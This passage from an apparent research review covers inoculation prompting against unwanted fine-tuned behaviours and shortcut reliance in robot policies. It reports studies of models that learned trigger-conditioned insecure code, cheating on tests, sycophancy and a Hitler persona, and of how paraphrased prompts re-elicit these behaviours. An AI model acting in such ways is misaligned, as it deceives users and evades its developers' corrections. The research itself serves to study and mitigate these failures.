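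The formula predicts that the best prompts are those that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour and how well it worked was 0.90 in the restaurant test and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests.

It also predicts that a prompt that brings out the desired behaviour along with the unwanted one will suppress the learning of both. In a small test, fine-tuning on playful, brief answers with a prompt for brevity produced a model that was playful but not brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. A prompt that describes a shortcut too broadly could likewise keep a model from learning the core feature.

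Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, since the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, though it didn't have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

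Tan and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the prompt matters. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the code prevented broad misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the errors did not. In another experiment, the prompt described the behaviour only through an invented fact, and it did not work until they had taught the model that fact. They use the same idea to explain why insecure code does less harm when it is presented as teaching material, because the context already accounts for the flaws.

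### An unknown or misdescribed pattern

In the restaurant test, a prompt that named food or shoe size did much worse than one that correctly named ambiance. Small changes in wording can matter too. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". They acknowledge that their method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance.

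A training prompt can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a feature even if it describes that feature only vaguely. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code that was insecure whenever the request contained a secret trigger. A training prompt that described malicious behaviour in response to "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect, even though it didn't name the token or identify the affected examples. A prompt that described malice without mentioning any trigger was much less effective. The designer therefore needed to know what kind of pattern to expect, but not its details.

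Another language model could look for the pattern, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's shortcut tests. Each pattern their model proposed came with a plain-English description, which could serve as a draft inoculation prompt. A pattern that the second model also misses would remain unaddressed.

Some behaviours are hard to elicit with any prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to elicit the behaviours they described, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a better prompt. The formula above predicts that a prompt the model refuses to follow protects no better than an irrelevant one. However, some prompts in the coding test of Wichers and colleagues worked even though they had produced no cheating in the untrained model, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

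Part of the benefit may not depend on what the prompt means. A model can learn to behave in a certain way only when a particular sentence is present, so the behaviour stops when the sentence is removed. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven set-ups and argue that this effect can lead researchers to misread their results. When they varied the wording of the training prompts, desired behaviours that had disappeared sometimes returned, but so did unwanted ones. They couldn't determine how much of the benefit comes from this effect, and the amount seems to depend strongly on the set-up. The effect probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, because irrelevant prompts also change between training and use, yet they did much worse in both of the 2025 papers.

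### A shortcut the prompt brings back

Inoculation changes when the model uses the shortcut, but the model can still use it. When Wichers and colleagues put a sentence about ambiance back into the test prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model fine-tuned without inoculation did.

Prompts similar to an inoculation prompt can also trigger the behaviour it suppresses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that led models to identify as Hitler. When the training included an inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, no model identified as Hitler by default. With the prompt present, however, models did so in 90 per cent of answers, and slight paraphrases of it also triggered the behaviour. In a related experiment, inoculation reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 11 to 6 per cent, and some harmless-looking system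 prompts raised the rate significantly.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a behaviour back by comparing the internal states they produce in the fine-tuned model. The behaviour returned more strongly when this state was closer to the one in training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

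Using an invented word instead of English might keep users from bringing the behaviour back by accident. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used training prompts that placed the model in an environment named by an invented marker. The model's misalignment score on familiar kinds of question was 0.21 by default, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Even telling the model it was not in the marked environment often brought the behaviour back, because the model had associated the behaviour with the marker more than with the meaning of the sentence.

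*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) instead trains a new token to stand for the behaviour and deletes the token before deployment. This did better than other forms of inoculation and worked against cheating on tests, but it failed against flattery and harassment. Their analysis suggests that the model retains the behaviour, but users can no longer produce the input that triggers it. That may be good enough for a spurious feature, provided no ordinary text puts the model in the same state.

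### Instructions in a familiar scene

Instructing a trained model to ignore the shortcut is simpler than changing its training, but it made only a small difference in the restaurant test. Wichers and colleagues added "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category" to the test prompt of a model trained in the ordinary way. The model had already learned to predict scores from ambiance, and nothing in its training had taught it to act on such an instruction.

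Robot policies make the problem easier to see, because an instruction and a scene can call for different movements. Xing and colleagues had found that robot policies picked up a Coke can when told to move a spoon. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured this more widely in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. They took three robot models already fine-tuned on LIBERO and gave them 50 new instructions that were feasible in familiar scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background. The figures are percentages:

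| Model | Success on familiar tasks | The same, with no instruction | Touched the newly requested object | Touched the object of the scene's old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

The usual test did not reveal this weakness. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of the familiar tasks, but it could have done most of them without an instruction. *LangForce* (2026) found the same with another robot model, which succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials when trained on images alone and 47.8 per cent when trained with instructions.

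Models do use the text in one group of LIBERO tasks, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task. Success there was 96 to 98 per cent with instructions and between 3 and 10 per cent without them. In the other groups, the scene usually reveals the task, so the instruction adds almost no information in training and a model gains almost nothing by using it.

Fang, Feng and colleagues describe the conflict with Bayes' rule. For an action a, a scene o and an instruction l,

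P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is how probable the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If the scene favours picking up the milk over the butter by 99 to 1, the word "butter" has to fit picking up the butter more than 99 times better than it fits picking up the milk to make the butter the more probable choice. A person would easily make that distinction, but a model that has only ever received the instruction "milk" in this scene has had no chance to learn it.

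When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, the models touched the requested object 64.4 per cent of the time, up from 39.0 per cent, and their success rate doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Some of this gain may come from having one fewer object in the way.

They also tried to strengthen the instruction without retraining the robot model. Their method predicts a movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

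movement = without + ω · (with − without)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 8 cm with it. With ω = 3, it moves 10 + 3 · (8 − 10) = 4 cm to the left. When a separately trained model predicted the movement without an instruction, π0.5 touched the correct object 46.3 per cent of the time, up from 30.8. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7 to 11.3 per cent. If the instruction hardly affects OpenVLA-OFT's movements, we should expect a small gain, because there is little difference to exaggerate.

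### Following the instruction to the wrong place

In the table, π0 depends on the instruction far more than OpenVLA-OFT does, since it fails most familiar tasks without one. But it touched the newly requested object less than a third of the time, which shows that a model can use an instruction without using it as intended.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated two shortcuts in six robot models by requesting a different object in an unchanged scene and recording where the gripper first closed. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location from the scene's old task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, even though it was no longer there. These models had learned to associate the word "butter" with a location on the table, so the instruction itself had become the spurious feature,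 because that association failed once the butter was moved.

The researchers then examined π0.5, the only model that sometimes found a moved object. Information from the instruction can reach its movements by two routes. It can pass through the image, where the object's name helps pick out the matching pixels, or it can go directly to the part of the model that produces the movements. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects:

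| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The model could therefore locate the object and used that ability somewhat, but the direct route usually overrode it. When the direct route was blocked and the objects were in their usual places, the model still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials. Tests in familiar scenes couldn't have revealed the shortcut, because both routes led the model to the same place.

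The same objection applies to exaggerating the whole effect of the instruction, which strengthens both routes. Zhang and colleagues instead amplify the route through the image and subtract the direct one. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the requested object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.
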